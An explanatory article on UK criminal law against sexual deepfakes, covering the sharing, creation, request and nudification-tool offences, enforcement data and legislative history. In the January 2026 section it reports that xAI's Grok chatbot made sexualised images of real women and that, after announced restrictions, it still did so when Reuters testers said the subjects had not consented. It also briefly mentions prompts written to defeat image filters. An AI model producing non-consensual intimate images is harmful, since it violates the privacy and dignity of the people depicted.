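# United Kingdom laws on sexually explicit deepfakes and nudification tools

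## How sharing a sexual deepfake became a crime, 2015 to 2024

A sexually explicit deepfake is a fabricated or altered image or video that makes a real person appear naked or in a sexual act. If a man in England or Wales uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to a "nudify" website and later posts the resulting nude picture online, he now commits one crime by making the picture and another by posting it. Parliament has also legislated against the people who make and supply such websites. Before 31 January 2024, none of these acts was an intimate image offence.

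The website in the example is a nudification tool, which is an app, website or model that turns a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual one. It needs a single photograph and no skill. The law professor Clare McGlynn and the legal researcher Rüya Tuna Toparlak (2024) explain in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* that people also paste a face onto existing pornography, generate a new scene with AI, or use ordinary photo-editing software. They advise against the phrase "deepfake porn" because pornography generally means consensual material. All these practices are forms of intimate image abuse, which means taking, making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without consent.

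### How common the abuse is

Figures for deepfakes alone are scarce because most counts mix them with real images. SWGfL, the charity behind the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, estimates that over 369,000 women in the country experience intimate image abuse each year. Its chief executive, David Wright, gave that estimate in an announcement by Ofcom (2026), the online safety regulator, but did not explain how it was calculated. It covers both real and fabricated images. In a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) found that 22.6% had experienced some form of intimate image abuse. Women and men reported it at similar rates, but women reported greater harm. This figure also includes real images, and it is a poor guide to the British rate because it pools all ten countries.

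Crest Advisory, a crime and justice consultancy, described a nationally representative survey of 1,700 people in a submission to Ofcom. Of those surveyed, 243 (about 14%) had seen a sexual or intimate deepfake of a stranger and 160 (about 9%) had seen one of somebody they knew. Social media was the most common place to see them in both groups, at 56% and 62% respectively. Pornography sites came second for images of strangers, and messaging platforms came second for images of people the respondents knew. Many people can see the same image, so these figures do not show how many victims there are. On behalf of UK policing, Crest Advisory has also invited victims to describe anonymously how the abuse affected them and whether they reported it. Because that survey is opt-in, it can describe victims' experiences but cannot measure how many victims there are.

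The Revenge Porn Helpline receives very few reports of deepfakes. In *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, Sophie Mortimer counted 63 reports of people sharing synthetic sexual images in 2025, up from 58 in 2024. The helpline had 4,390 direct contacts by phone or email in 2025. Mortimer does not conclude that the abuse is rare. People who make these images often want approval from their peers or want to produce the "best" content, and the person depicted may never find out. Of those who knew that somebody had shared such images of them, 84% identified as female, according to the helpline's *International Women's Day 2026* (2026).

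Nudification tools have had a large audience for years. One website drew 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021, and the app ClothOff had more than half a million subscribers by May 2024. There is less evidence on public opinion. McGlynn and Toparlak cite a 2024 survey by the magazine *Glamour* in which 91% of the women surveyed thought deepfakes were a threat to women's safety, but a magazine's survey of women is weak evidence of what the whole population thinks.

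### The "revenge porn" offence of 2015

Section 33 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, popularly known as the revenge porn offence, made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of the person in it and with intent to cause that person distress. The maximum sentence was two years. The offence covered a former partner who published a real picture out of spite, but for two unrelated reasons it did not cover the man with the holiday photograph.

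The sharing offence in the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 applied only to images derived at least partly from a real photograph or film, so it did not cover a picture generated entirely by computer, however lifelike. A nudified snapshot does derive from a real photograph, but section 35 excluded images that were "private and sexual" only because somebody had altered them or combined them with something else. The government's explanatory notes give the example of an innocent photograph of one person merged with a sexual photograph of another. The offence still covered retouched versions of pictures that were already private and sexual.

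The prosecution also had to prove that he meant to distress his colleague, and under section 33(8) a court could not find that he did merely because distress was the natural result. A man who posted a picture to amuse friends or impress strangers could therefore escape conviction even if the picture was real. The barristers' chambers 5KBW note that lawyers considered this requirement an important factor in the low number of prosecutions. In 2021, after a campaign by the domestic abuse charity Refuge, Parliament extended the offence to threats to share images, but it still required intent to cause distress and still excluded altered images.

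### The Law Commission's report of 2022

The Ministry of Justice had already asked the Law Commission in 2019 for a wider review. The Commission, the independent statutory body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, received 354 written responses to its consultation and reported on 7 July 2022.

The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) proposed a base offence of intentionally taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent, whatever the motive. More than 300 respondents supported this offence, which would carry a maximum sentence of six months. The report also proposed three more serious offences, with maximums of two or three years: taking or sharing an image to cause humiliation, alarm or distress; doing so for sexual gratification; and threatening to share one. The Commission based the higher sentences on the offender's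 greater culpability, and did not suggest that victims suffer more when the motive is worse. A separate offence covered installing hidden cameras.

The Commission recommended that the offences of sharing an intimate image and threatening to share one should apply equally to original, altered and wholly created images, and it gave deepfakes and nudification apps as examples. It declined to recommend an offence of making an altered or created image. It accepted that making one may be common and can cause similar harm to other intimate image abuse, but concluded from its evidence that most of the harm comes from sharing the image or threatening to. It also rejected a possession offence, because it reasoned that people forget where they have stored files and that the police could not act on every report.

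In *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*, Colette Allen (2022) examined why the Commission judged that an offence of making a sexual deepfake would be disproportionate. The Commission thought that people who do not know a fabricated image of them exists suffer little or no harm from it, whereas secretly photographing someone invades their privacy more tangibly, whether or not they find out. It weighed that small harm against the maker's freedom of expression. Allen found this inconsistent with the Commission's recommendation that prosecutors should never have to prove actual harm in an intimate image case. If the wrong lies in the act itself, Allen argued, making the image is equally wrong. Allen added that any such file can leak or be hacked, and that women who fear becoming targets say less online, so freedom of expression is also a reason to criminalise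 making these images.

The Commission's argument is weakest where it relies on the victim's knowledge. It accepted that filming someone with a hidden camera wrongs them even if they never find out, so a victim's ignorance alone cannot explain why a secret deepfake should be lawful. The rest of the argument depends on how far an invented body intrudes on a real person's privacy, and reasonable people could disagree about that in 2022. The Commission had a stronger case on possession, since its examples included people who once had consent to hold an image and simply failed to delete it.

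### Section 66B: the sharing offence

According to the Law Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, the government accepted the recommendations on 25 November 2022. It put those on sharing and threats into its online safety legislation. Section 188 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* added section 66B, which contains four offences, to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 66B applies only in England and Wales and took effect on 31 January 2024. The 2015 Act still covers incidents between April 2015 and that date, according to the Revenge Porn Helpline's *Intimate image abuse laws in the UK*.

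| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sharing, 66B(1) | Intentional sharing, no consent, no reasonable belief in consent | Six months, in a magistrates' court |
| Sharing to cause distress, 66B(2) | Intentional sharing, no consent, intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation | Two years |
| Sharing for sexual gratification, 66B(3) | Intentional sharing for the gratification of the sharer or somebody else, no consent, no reasonable belief in consent | Two years |
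| Threatening to share, 66B(4) | A threat, with intent that the victim or someone who knows them will fear it, or recklessness about that | Two years |

Courts can impose a fine, a prison sentence, or both. If the prosecution fails to prove the motive for the second or third offence, a jury or magistrates can still convict the defendant of the basic offence.

Two phrases extend the offence to fabricated images. The picture must show, "or appear to show", another person in an intimate state, and the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* defines photographs and films to include images "made or altered by computer graphics or in any other way" that look like photographs or films. The offence therefore covers pictures made without any photographic source, which the 2015 offence did not. It does not cover drawings that don't look like photographs or films.

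Sharing an image means giving or showing it to another person, or making it available to them, by any means. Handing someone a phone that displays the image is enough. Consent can be general or can cover one act of sharing. To judge whether a belief in consent was reasonable, the court looks at all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out whether the person consented. The distress offence has no reasonable-belief element, so a defendant who reasonably but mistakenly believed there was consent can still be convicted. Reasonable excuse is a defence only to the basic offence, and the defendant has to prove it.

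A person is in an "intimate state" if the image shows them in a sexual act, doing something a reasonable person would consider sexual, using the toilet, or with their genitals, buttocks or breasts exposed. Exposure includes parts covered only by underwear or visible through wet clothing. It also includes parts hidden by a hand, an object or a digital alteration such as a black bar, if the hidden area is no larger than underwear would typically cover. The main exclusion is for things of a kind ordinarily seen in public, such as a kiss, but it does not apply to breastfeeding. A fabricated picture of a colleague in a bikini is less clearly covered than a fabricated nude, because people ordinarily see bikinis in public.

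For the threat offence, the prosecution need not prove that the image exists. If the man in the example told his colleague that he had a nude picture of her and would post it, he could be guilty even if he had never opened the website.

Section 66C exempts an image taken in a public place if the person was voluntarily in an intimate state and had no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as a photograph of a streaker at a football match. It also exempts an image that the person had already agreed to share publicly. Neither exemption is likely to help the maker of a deepfake. The person depicted may have posted the original photograph publicly, but she never published the nude version and was never in the state it appears to show. The remaining exemptions concern the medical care of children under 16 and ordinary family photographs of children.

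### Charges under the new law

Police began recording the offence in large numbers. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Latest data shows image-based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* reports that police recorded 209,079 sexual offences in the year to March 2025, up 11%, and that section 66B and the new crime of cyberflashing (sending someone a picture of genitals) together accounted for around 13,000 of the additional offences. Few intimate image offences have led to a charge. In *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, Fflur Jones used freedom of information requests to collect case outcomes for Refuge from 25 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales. Those forces recorded 21,905 intimate image offences between July 2021 and February 2026, and 1,047 of them (4.8%) led to a charge or summons.

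Recorded offences rose from 4,058 in the year to June 2022 to 5,151 in the year to June 2025, but annual charges barely changed, from 236 to 233, so the charge rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%. Removing the need to prove intent to distress has so far not produced more charges in these forces. In 56% of all cases, the police had identified a suspect but charged nobody, and in more than half of those the victim had withdrawn or could not support the investigation. Charge rates ranged from 0.9% in Dyfed-Powys to 10.4% in Cheshire, which suggests that police practice matters as well as the evidence in each case.

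These figures do not give a charge rate for deepfakes, because section 66B covers real and fabricated images in the same words and a count of offences cannot separate them. Jones says that survivors often do not have the images themselves and that police can be slow to take evidence from the suspect's devices, which is probably a major obstacle in deepfake cases. The Centre for Women's Justice's *Super-complaint launches over systemic failings to police image-based abuse* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 campaigners submitted a formal super-complaint about police investigations of image-based abuse, with testimony from more than 100 survivors.

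### Two kinds of law in one Act

The Online Safety Act creates crimes for individuals, such as the section 66B offence, which police investigate and courts punish. It also places duties on online services, which Ofcom enforces with fines of up to 10% of a company's global annual revenue. Under section 66D, the provider of an internet service does not "share" an image merely because a user posts it there, so the platform answers to Ofcom for how it deals with such images, while the user faces the criminal courts. The Act connects the platform duties to the crimes through a list of priority offences, which includes sharing and threatening to share intimate images. Services must work to prevent users from encountering content that involves these offences, as well as remove it.

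Older, stricter laws cover images of people under 18. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent image of a child, and the Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it a crime to possess one. If the man had chosen a photograph of a 17-year-old, he would have committed an offence as soon as the website returned the picture.

Suppose a man uploads an adult colleague's holiday photograph to a nudification website, keeps the nude version to himself for some weeks, and then posts it. Under the law that took effect in January 2024, posting it is a crime under section 66B(1) even if he meant it as a joke. If he did it to humiliate her or for somebody's sexual gratification, it is also one of the offences with a maximum sentence of two years. But he committed no offence under the 2023 Act by making the nude version and keeping it to himself. Uploading the original was not sharing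 an intimate image either, because it was an ordinary holiday picture.

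## The campaign to criminalise creation, and the law in force since February 2026

Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to turn someone's photograph into a nude without their consent, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. The Law Commission had advised against such an offence in 2022. Ministers proposed one anyway in April 2024, but it depended on the maker's motive. In early 2025 they accepted a broader offence that depends on consent alone.

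### From a motive test to a consent test

The 2024 proposal was an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill. Prosecutors would have had to prove why the defendant made the image, for example to cause distress or for sexual gratification. McGlynn (2024), in *New Criminal Offence to Create Deepfake Porn*, welcomed the plan and reported that the largest website for sexual deepfakes and a notorious nudification app immediately withdrew access for UK users. The law had not yet changed, so the operators were reacting to an announcement and could restore access just as easily.

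The July 2024 general election came before Parliament had passed the amendment. The law firm Howard Kennedy doubted that the amendment would have worked well, and questioned whether the person shown in a deepfake could prove its maker's purpose.

Labour's manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, but the New Statesman (2025) noted that the new government's first legislative programme contained no detail on how. Baroness Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to criminalise making these images or asking for them. Such bills rarely become law without government support. On 7 January 2025 the government announced that it would legislate through its own Crime and Policing Bill, according to Queen Mary University of London, but its version still required proof of motive.

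Owen pressed the issue through amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the Lords were already debating. The government gave way and agreed to adopt a consent-based text that Owen had drafted with Clare McGlynn, as Durham University (2025) reported, and to cover requests as well as creation. *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, in the *Solicitors Journal*, reports that ministers moved the offences out of the Crime and Policing Bill so that they would become law sooner. The Lords agreed an amendment on 5 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. Campaigners also won a wider definition of an intimate image and more time to prosecute.

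Durham University employs McGlynn and has an interest in crediting her, but members of the Lords credited her too. Durham's *Reforming Criminal Laws on Deepfakes and Image-based Sexual Abuse* records that Lord Browne of Ladyton read her evidence to the House, calling it "overwhelmingly persuasive", in answer to suggestions that no crime occurred until somebody saw or shared the image. McGlynn also wrote a briefing on human rights law that, by her account, helped to change the government's mind.

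Survivors shaped the request offence in particular. One of them, who campaigns under the name Jodie, told her story in a BBC radio documentary that McGlynn (2024) used to argue for reform. The man in her case had passed her pictures to other people and asked them to make the deepfakes, so a law against creation alone might have missed him. Jodie joined the End Violence Against Women Coalition, *Glamour* magazine and the campaign group #NotYourPorn in calling for a single law on all image-based abuse.

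### The arguments about motive

McGlynn and Toparlak compare making a sexual deepfake with voyeurism. A man who secretly films a woman undressing commits a crime even if only he watches the film. They see no reason for the law to be more lenient when he uses software to make a similar picture without going near her. They also argue that women feel threatened by the existence of such a file, because its owner can post it at any moment.

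The comparison is limited because a hidden camera records a person's actual body, while a nudification tool invents the nudity. McGlynn and Toparlak reply that victims experience the images as real. One victim found that the original photographs, which she had once treasured, now felt like pictures of an assault. This is good evidence of harm to people who find out about the images. If the person never finds out, the case for criminalising creation rests on the principle that nobody should make sexual material out of another person without asking, and on the risk that the file will leak.

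Opponents of a creation offence sometimes liken a private deepfake to a sexual fantasy, which no law forbids. McGlynn and Toparlak answer that a deepfake, unlike a fantasy, leaves a file behind. They add that criminal law influences what people consider acceptable, and that if creation were banned, operators of nudification websites could no longer claim a lawful purpose when payment companies and search engines decide whether to deal with them.

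One advantage of a motive test is that it limits punishment to people who set out to humiliate somebody or use them sexually, and spares those who try a tool out of curiosity and delete the result. It also keeps the police further out of private life. But it makes the offence hardest to prove when the maker has said nothing about his reasons, and he can claim that he was only joking or testing the software. The Law Commission had rejected a motive requirement for the basic sharing offence. Courts can still take a cruel motive into account when sentencing.

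A motive test in the adult offence would protect few teenagers from prosecution. McGlynn and Toparlak report that pupils commonly use nudification apps in schools, so a broad offence could bring many teenagers before the courts. But most of their classmates are under 18, and the older law on indecent images of children already covers those pictures, whatever the motive and with much heavier penalties. The test would help only teenagers who made images of someone aged 18 or over, and many of them would have a prohibited motive anyway. Prosecutors' discretion not to charge a child probably matters more than the wording of the adult offence.

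### What the offences cover

Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added sections 66E to 66H to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Under section 66E, a person commits the creation offence by intentionally creating a purported intimate image of another person who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they do. A purported intimate image has three features:

- It looks like a real photograph or film of the person, or contains something that does, but is at least partly fabricated.
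- It appears to show an adult. If the picture sends mixed signals about age, the predominant impression decides.
- It appears to show the person in an intimate state, which has almost the same meaning as in the sharing offence.

The man with the holiday photograph meets every part of this definition. His colleague did not agree to the nude, even if she agreed to the original photograph. SWGfL's *The Law and Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Images (‘Deepfakes’)* explains the offence to the public with a very similar example, a fake nude of a colleague. Consent and reasonable belief work as they do in the sharing offence.

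Section 66E excludes ordinary editing of a real intimate photograph. Somebody who crops or brightens one does not create a purported intimate image, because the edit adds no nudity or sexual act. The exclusion does not apply if the edit adds another person to the picture.

A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. The Act gives no examples, but it requires the Secretary of State to review the defence and report to Parliament within two years of commencement, which means by early February 2028.

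Under section 66F, a man who posts his colleague's photograph on a forum and asks whether anyone can digitally undress her commits the request offence even if nobody replies. The offence applies wherever in the world the recipients are. That rule does not mention the location of the person asking, so it is less help against a stranger overseas who asks for images of a British woman.

Accepting an offer to create an image, or complying with the offer's conditions, can count as a request. A forum member who asks for a particular pose in an image that somebody else has already requested can also commit the offence. Consent must cover the specific request, so a woman who lets her partner ask one artist for a nude of her has not agreed to his asking a public forum.

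The Act is less clear about a tool that blocks the image. If the man uploads the photograph and a filter blocks the result, he has created nothing, and English law does not generally punish attempts at offences that only magistrates can try. He may still have committed the request offence, but section 66F concerns requests to "persons", and a court would have to decide whether a prompt typed into an automated website is a request to the company behind it. A prompt posted publicly on social media is easier to prosecute because other people can see it.

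Bikini edits are the hardest cases under the definition, because the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* treats a body covered only by underwear as exposed but excludes what people ordinarily see in public. A fake of a colleague in lingerie is therefore probably a crime, while a fake of her in an ordinary bikini probably is not, even though the two may look similar and humiliate her equally. A see-through bikini or a sexual act would strengthen the prosecution's case. The wording of the request also matters, because a man who asks a chatbot to strip a woman naked and receives a picture of her in a bikini may have committed the request offence but not the creation offence.

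Only magistrates' courts can try these offences, and the maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum prison term will rise to 51 weeks if the government brings a long-dormant sentencing provision into force. Some other countries allow longer sentences for creating sexual deepfakes. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, lists maximums of one year in the Netherlands, three in the Australian state of Victoria and seven in South Korea, which also punishes people for possessing or watching them.

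Prosecutors normally have six months from the date of an offence to start a case in a magistrates' court. Section 66H gives them three years, as long as they charge within six months of having enough evidence. If the man makes the picture in March 2026 and his colleague discovers it two years later, prosecutors can still charge him. The basic sharing offence began without an extension. Schedule 13 to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will provide one, but it had not come into force by July 2026. At that point, prosecutors still had longer to charge somebody for making a picture than for sharing it without a proven motive.

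### The delay, and how Grok ended it

The Data (Use and Access) Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, but section 138 needed a separate order from ministers to take effect. The government's guidance *Data Use and Access Act 2025* set out four stages for bringing the Act into force, but its descriptions of them do not mention the image offences. Members of the Lords asked for a date, but on 24 November 2025 the justice minister Baroness Levitt promised only to bring section 138 into force "as soon as practicable", taking into account the effect on the criminal justice system.

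A public outcry in January 2026 over Grok, the AI chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, changed the government's timetable. Users of the social network X can ask Grok to edit pictures, and people were using it to make sexualised images of women from their photographs, often by replacing their clothes with bikinis. Somebody made fake bikini images of the Labour MP Jess Asato after she criticised the spread of deepfake pornography, according to *UK Lawmaker Says She Is Suing Elon Musk's Company* (2026), an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle.

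Police records are a poor measure of the episode. North Yorkshire Police searched their crime summaries from 1 August 2025 to 19 January 2026 for the word "grok" and found nothing, and Cleveland Police held no information on crimes involving Grok. A keyword search finds a case only if a victim reported it and an officer named the chatbot in the summary. Creating the images was also not yet an offence.

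The Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, told the Commons that the new law would take effect within weeks. The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* attributes the decision to the Grok controversy. Kendall said the law would apply to people who "seek to create" such images on X, which suggests the government thinks the request offence covers prompts to a chatbot. She also promised to make creation a priority offence under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom opened an investigation into X. A minister signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* on 15 January. Four days later, Baroness Levitt said the earlier delay had been needed to prepare the criminal justice system. That may have been true, but ministers set a date within weeks once the pressure grew.

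The offences are not retrospective, so the delay means that nobody can face a creation charge for an image made in January 2026. Prosecutors can still use the sharing offence if somebody posted the image and it shows an intimate state, although many bikini edits may not show one.

xAI announced in January that it had restricted explicit images of real people. Reuters journalists tested Grok in February and found that it still produced them, even when the journalists warned it that the people shown had not consented, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). Asato has sued xAI for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. Her claim also concerns a fake video that shows somebody drugging her with chloroform for a sexual assault. She wants the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok, as Stanciuc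 (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reported. The case could give her a remedy against the company without anyone identifying the users.

### Police and courts since February 2026

Neither the police nor prosecutors appear to have published a national count of charges or convictions for the creation and request offences. Press reports describe stalled investigations more often than prosecutions. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reports that police failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several Grok cases, including one involving the broadcaster and campaigner Jess Davies. Victims said that requests to X for information went unanswered, and some suspects were abroad.

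A username rarely identifies anybody, so investigators usually need the platform to disclose an email address or connection record, and then an internet provider to match it to a customer. If the platform does not respond, the case can end there, however clear the image is. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) argues that the legislation has outpaced the systems investigators need to enforce it. The industry body techUK says that every police force can carry out digital investigations, but that forces have not made them a routine part of their response to violence against women.

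Two convictions show other ways police have caught men who made AI images. Tech Times UK's *Woman Thought Abusive Ex Was Behind AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Paris Shears suspected a former partner of sending her threats and making fake intimate images of her. DNA evidence instead identified Jakob Ward, a childhood friend she had been confiding in. He had also sent threatening packages, which gave police physical evidence that a purely online offender would not leave.

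In September 2026 a London court sentenced a 32-year-old engineer to two years and four months. He had taken thousands of photographs of women and children and used AI to turn some into sexual images, according to Madata.GR's *Ποινή φυλάκισης σε παιδόφιλο στην Αγγλία που χρησιμοποιούσε AI για σεξουαλικές εικόνες* (2026). The report describes him admitting offences concerning child abuse images, so his sentence does not show what a court would impose for a deepfake of an adult.

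### Removing the images after conviction

A conviction alone does not destroy the image, but courts can already make a deprivation order, which takes away the image and any phone, laptop or hard drive that contains it. Copies in an online account may survive.

Section 102 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates image deletion orders to deal with those copies. A court will be able to order an offender to destroy physical copies, delete files so that nobody can recover them, and take posts down or hide them permanently. The order can also cover other intimate images of the same victim in the offender's possession. A court that declines to make an order for the image in the case must give reasons. Disobeying an order without a reasonable excuse carries up to five years in prison, ten times the present maximum for making the image. The order binds only the offender, so it cannot compel anyone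 else who has downloaded the picture to delete it.

These orders were not in force on 26 July 2026. The Act became law on 29 April, and DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June. Section 102 will not apply to offences committed before it comes into force, so victims of those offences will have to rely on deprivation orders and on platforms' willingness to remove posts.

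### Scotland and Northern Ireland

The creation and request offences apply only in England and Wales. The other two legal systems in the United Kingdom give less protection to adults:

| Place | Sharing a sexual deepfake | Making or requesting one |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | A crime without proof of motive | A crime since 6 February 2026 |
| Scotland | A crime if the sharer intends fear, alarm or distress, or is reckless about causing it | No specific offence; the government has consulted on one |
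| Northern Ireland | Outside the intimate image offence, which excludes altered images | No specific offence; the justice minister plans one |

In Northern Ireland, the Department of Justice has consulted on making it a crime to create, request, share or threaten to share a sexual deepfake of an adult. As of late August 2026, Bailie expected the minister to add these offences to the Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill as it passed through the Assembly. Until they take effect, a man in Belfast who nudifies an adult colleague's photograph and posts the result commits no intimate image offence, though he may break other laws, such as those on harassment. If the colleague were 17, he would commit a crime just by making the picture, because Northern Ireland's law on indecent images of children already covers fabricated ones.

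## The ban on making and supplying nudification tools, 2025 to 2026

Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to make or supply a nudification tool, with a maximum sentence of three years. The separate offence of creating a sexually explicit deepfake covers only the person who uses such a tool. The main reason for banning the tools themselves is that when police catch one user, the website stays open to everyone else.

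### From the Children's Commissioner's call to the Act

In April 2025 Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, asked the government to ban apps that make sexually explicit images of children. The apps were legal even though the images were already illegal. Teenage girls told her office they were afraid that somebody would use one of these apps on them, and some posted fewer pictures of themselves as a result. Interviews like these show that the tools affect girls who have never been victims, but they cannot measure how many girls have been victims.

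Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a House of Lords speech citing a Girlguiding survey in which 59% of respondents aged 11 to 21 were concerned that AI could be used to fake images of them. The speech also cited research by the online safety organisation Internet Matters, which found that teenagers considered sexually explicit deepfakes worse than real images, partly because the maker can be anonymous and the victim may not know the image exists.

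On 18 December 2025, the government committed to a ban in its strategy to halve violence against women and girls within a decade. According to BBC News' *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps* (2025), ministers promised to make it illegal to create or supply AI tools that appear to remove someone's clothing. Refuge welcomed the plan as a way of "targeting the problem at its root".

Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer who had led an independent review of pornography, proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill on nudification tools. Ministers responded with their own clause on 23 February 2026. The tool offence took effect two months after the bill became law, whereas the creation offence had taken more than seven months.

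### What section 66I covers

Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 added the tool offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 66I. A person commits it by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence covers a website that provides the tool without letting anyone download it, and a file that contains a trained AI model. It also covers things that facilitate the creation of images, which could include a chat bot that passes photographs to somebody else's model, or perhaps a set of prompts written to defeat another company's filters. The prosecution does not have to show that the supplier charged money or that anybody used the tool.

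The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the developer made or supplied the thing for that use. The prosecution does not have to prove what the developer privately intended. If a website advertises that it can undress anyone, a line in its terms telling customers to upload only their own photographs is unlikely to protect the owner from conviction.

The ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence applies to every such generator, whether or not the people in the images consent. Consent matters only to the main defence, which requires the defendant to prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make these images of someone without consent. A business that makes fake nudes for adult performers could try to rely on this defence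 by checking that each customer is the person in the photograph. But because the defence requires "all" reasonable steps, a company that only blocked a few words in users' requests would struggle to meet it if it could easily have screened the finished pictures as well.

Section 66J adds defences for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom and those assisting it with online safety. A researcher who builds a nudification tool to train detection software might fit the crime-prevention defence, but would have to prove that this was the purpose. Lord Hanson told the Lords that a separate defence in the bill would let people authorised by the Secretary of State test AI systems for weaknesses (Hansard, 2026).

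The maximum sentence in the Crown Court is three years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Because the Crown Court can try the offence, the six-month deadline for magistrates' cases does not apply, and an attempt to make or supply a tool is also a crime. Offenders sentenced to at least 12 months in prison are subject to the notification rules for sex offenders, known as the sex offenders register.

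When a company commits the offence, section 66L also makes its directors, managers and similar officers guilty if they consented to it or connived in it. A director who was merely careless is not liable under that section. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, explains that section 250 of the Act makes a company criminally liable when a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority.

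### Possession, and the separate offence for child abuse tools

A man who uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to a nudification tool commits the creation offence, which carries a maximum of six months in prison. He does not commit the tool offence, because section 66I does not mention possessing or using a tool. If he downloads an ordinary image model and trains it to produce nudes, he could face three years for adapting it, even if he never gives the altered model to anyone.

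Bertin also wanted to make it a crime to possess a nudification tool. Baroness Levitt refused, arguing that the law already punished people who used the tools to create images without consent, according to Hansard's *Baroness Bertin debates involving the Ministry of Justice during the 2024 Parliament*. She also said a possession offence would treat very similar tools differently depending on how people reached them, because most users open a website or a chatbot and never download anything. The Lords added the offence anyway. In the Commons on 14 April 2026, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, asked MPs to remove it, saying it would make no "meaningful difference", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Section 66I became law without it.

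Levitt's second reason is less convincing because the government accepted the same inconsistency in its own offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make possessing one of those a crime:

| | Tools for intimate images of adults | Tools for child sexual abuse images |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply | The same acts, and possessing |
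| Main defence | The defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use | A supplier or possessor did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was |
| Maximum sentence | Three years | Five years |
| Where it applies | England and Wales | England and Wales, with matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland |
| In force | Since 29 June 2026 | Not by 25 August 2026 |

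Someone who receives a child abuse image generator without asking for it also has a defence to possession if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. The offence covers tools for making some drawings as well as realistic pictures.

The later start for section 72 leaves an odd gap for tools that produce only images of children. The tool offence in section 66I does not cover them because it depends on the definition of a purported intimate image, which must appear to show an adult. Most nudification tools also work on photographs of adults, so their makers can already be prosecuted under section 66I. The maker of a specialised child abuse model would probably break older laws by producing test images, but police would need to find those images.

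The volume of material makes the delay harder to justify. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024 (cited in National Crime Agency, 2026). It placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. These figures count only what analysts found, so better searching could explain part of the 260-fold increase, but hardly all of it.

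### General-purpose and openly released models

The reasonable-person test is easy to apply to dedicated nudification websites but harder to apply to image models that people use mainly for harmless pictures. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), a ten-page guide for police, came out on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The guide is non-statutory, and the courts will ultimately decide what a reasonable person would consider.

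According to Hansard, Levitt told the Lords that the offence could cover a tool even if generating intimate images was not its primary purpose. A company therefore cannot avoid liability simply by showing that its model has other uses. But a tool should not be covered merely because it can produce a fake nude, since ordinary photo-editing software has been able to do that for decades.

If a company offers a photo editor with weak filters, but tests them and fixes them when users get round them, most people would see an editor that some customers misuse. The prosecution's case would be much stronger if the company learned that thousands of users were undressing strangers in photos and kept the feature running, or if it advertised that the editor would make sexual pictures. Supply continues while the service is running, so a court could consider what the company learned after launch. The court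 could also ask whether a company took "all reasonable steps" if journalists still obtained such images after the company announced restrictions, as they did with Grok.

Careful developers cannot be sure how much they have to do, because the Act does not list the reasonable steps that a company on trial would have to prove it took. But a fixed list would soon go out of date, and companies might do nothing beyond it. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, complained from the opposite side that the government relied too much on intention and states of mind. Levitt replied that criminal law very rarely punishes accidents and that regulation is sometimes the better tool. The reasonable-person test is a compromise between these positions, because a developer cannot rely on a private claim of innocence but the prosecution still has to connect the tool with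 its abusive use.

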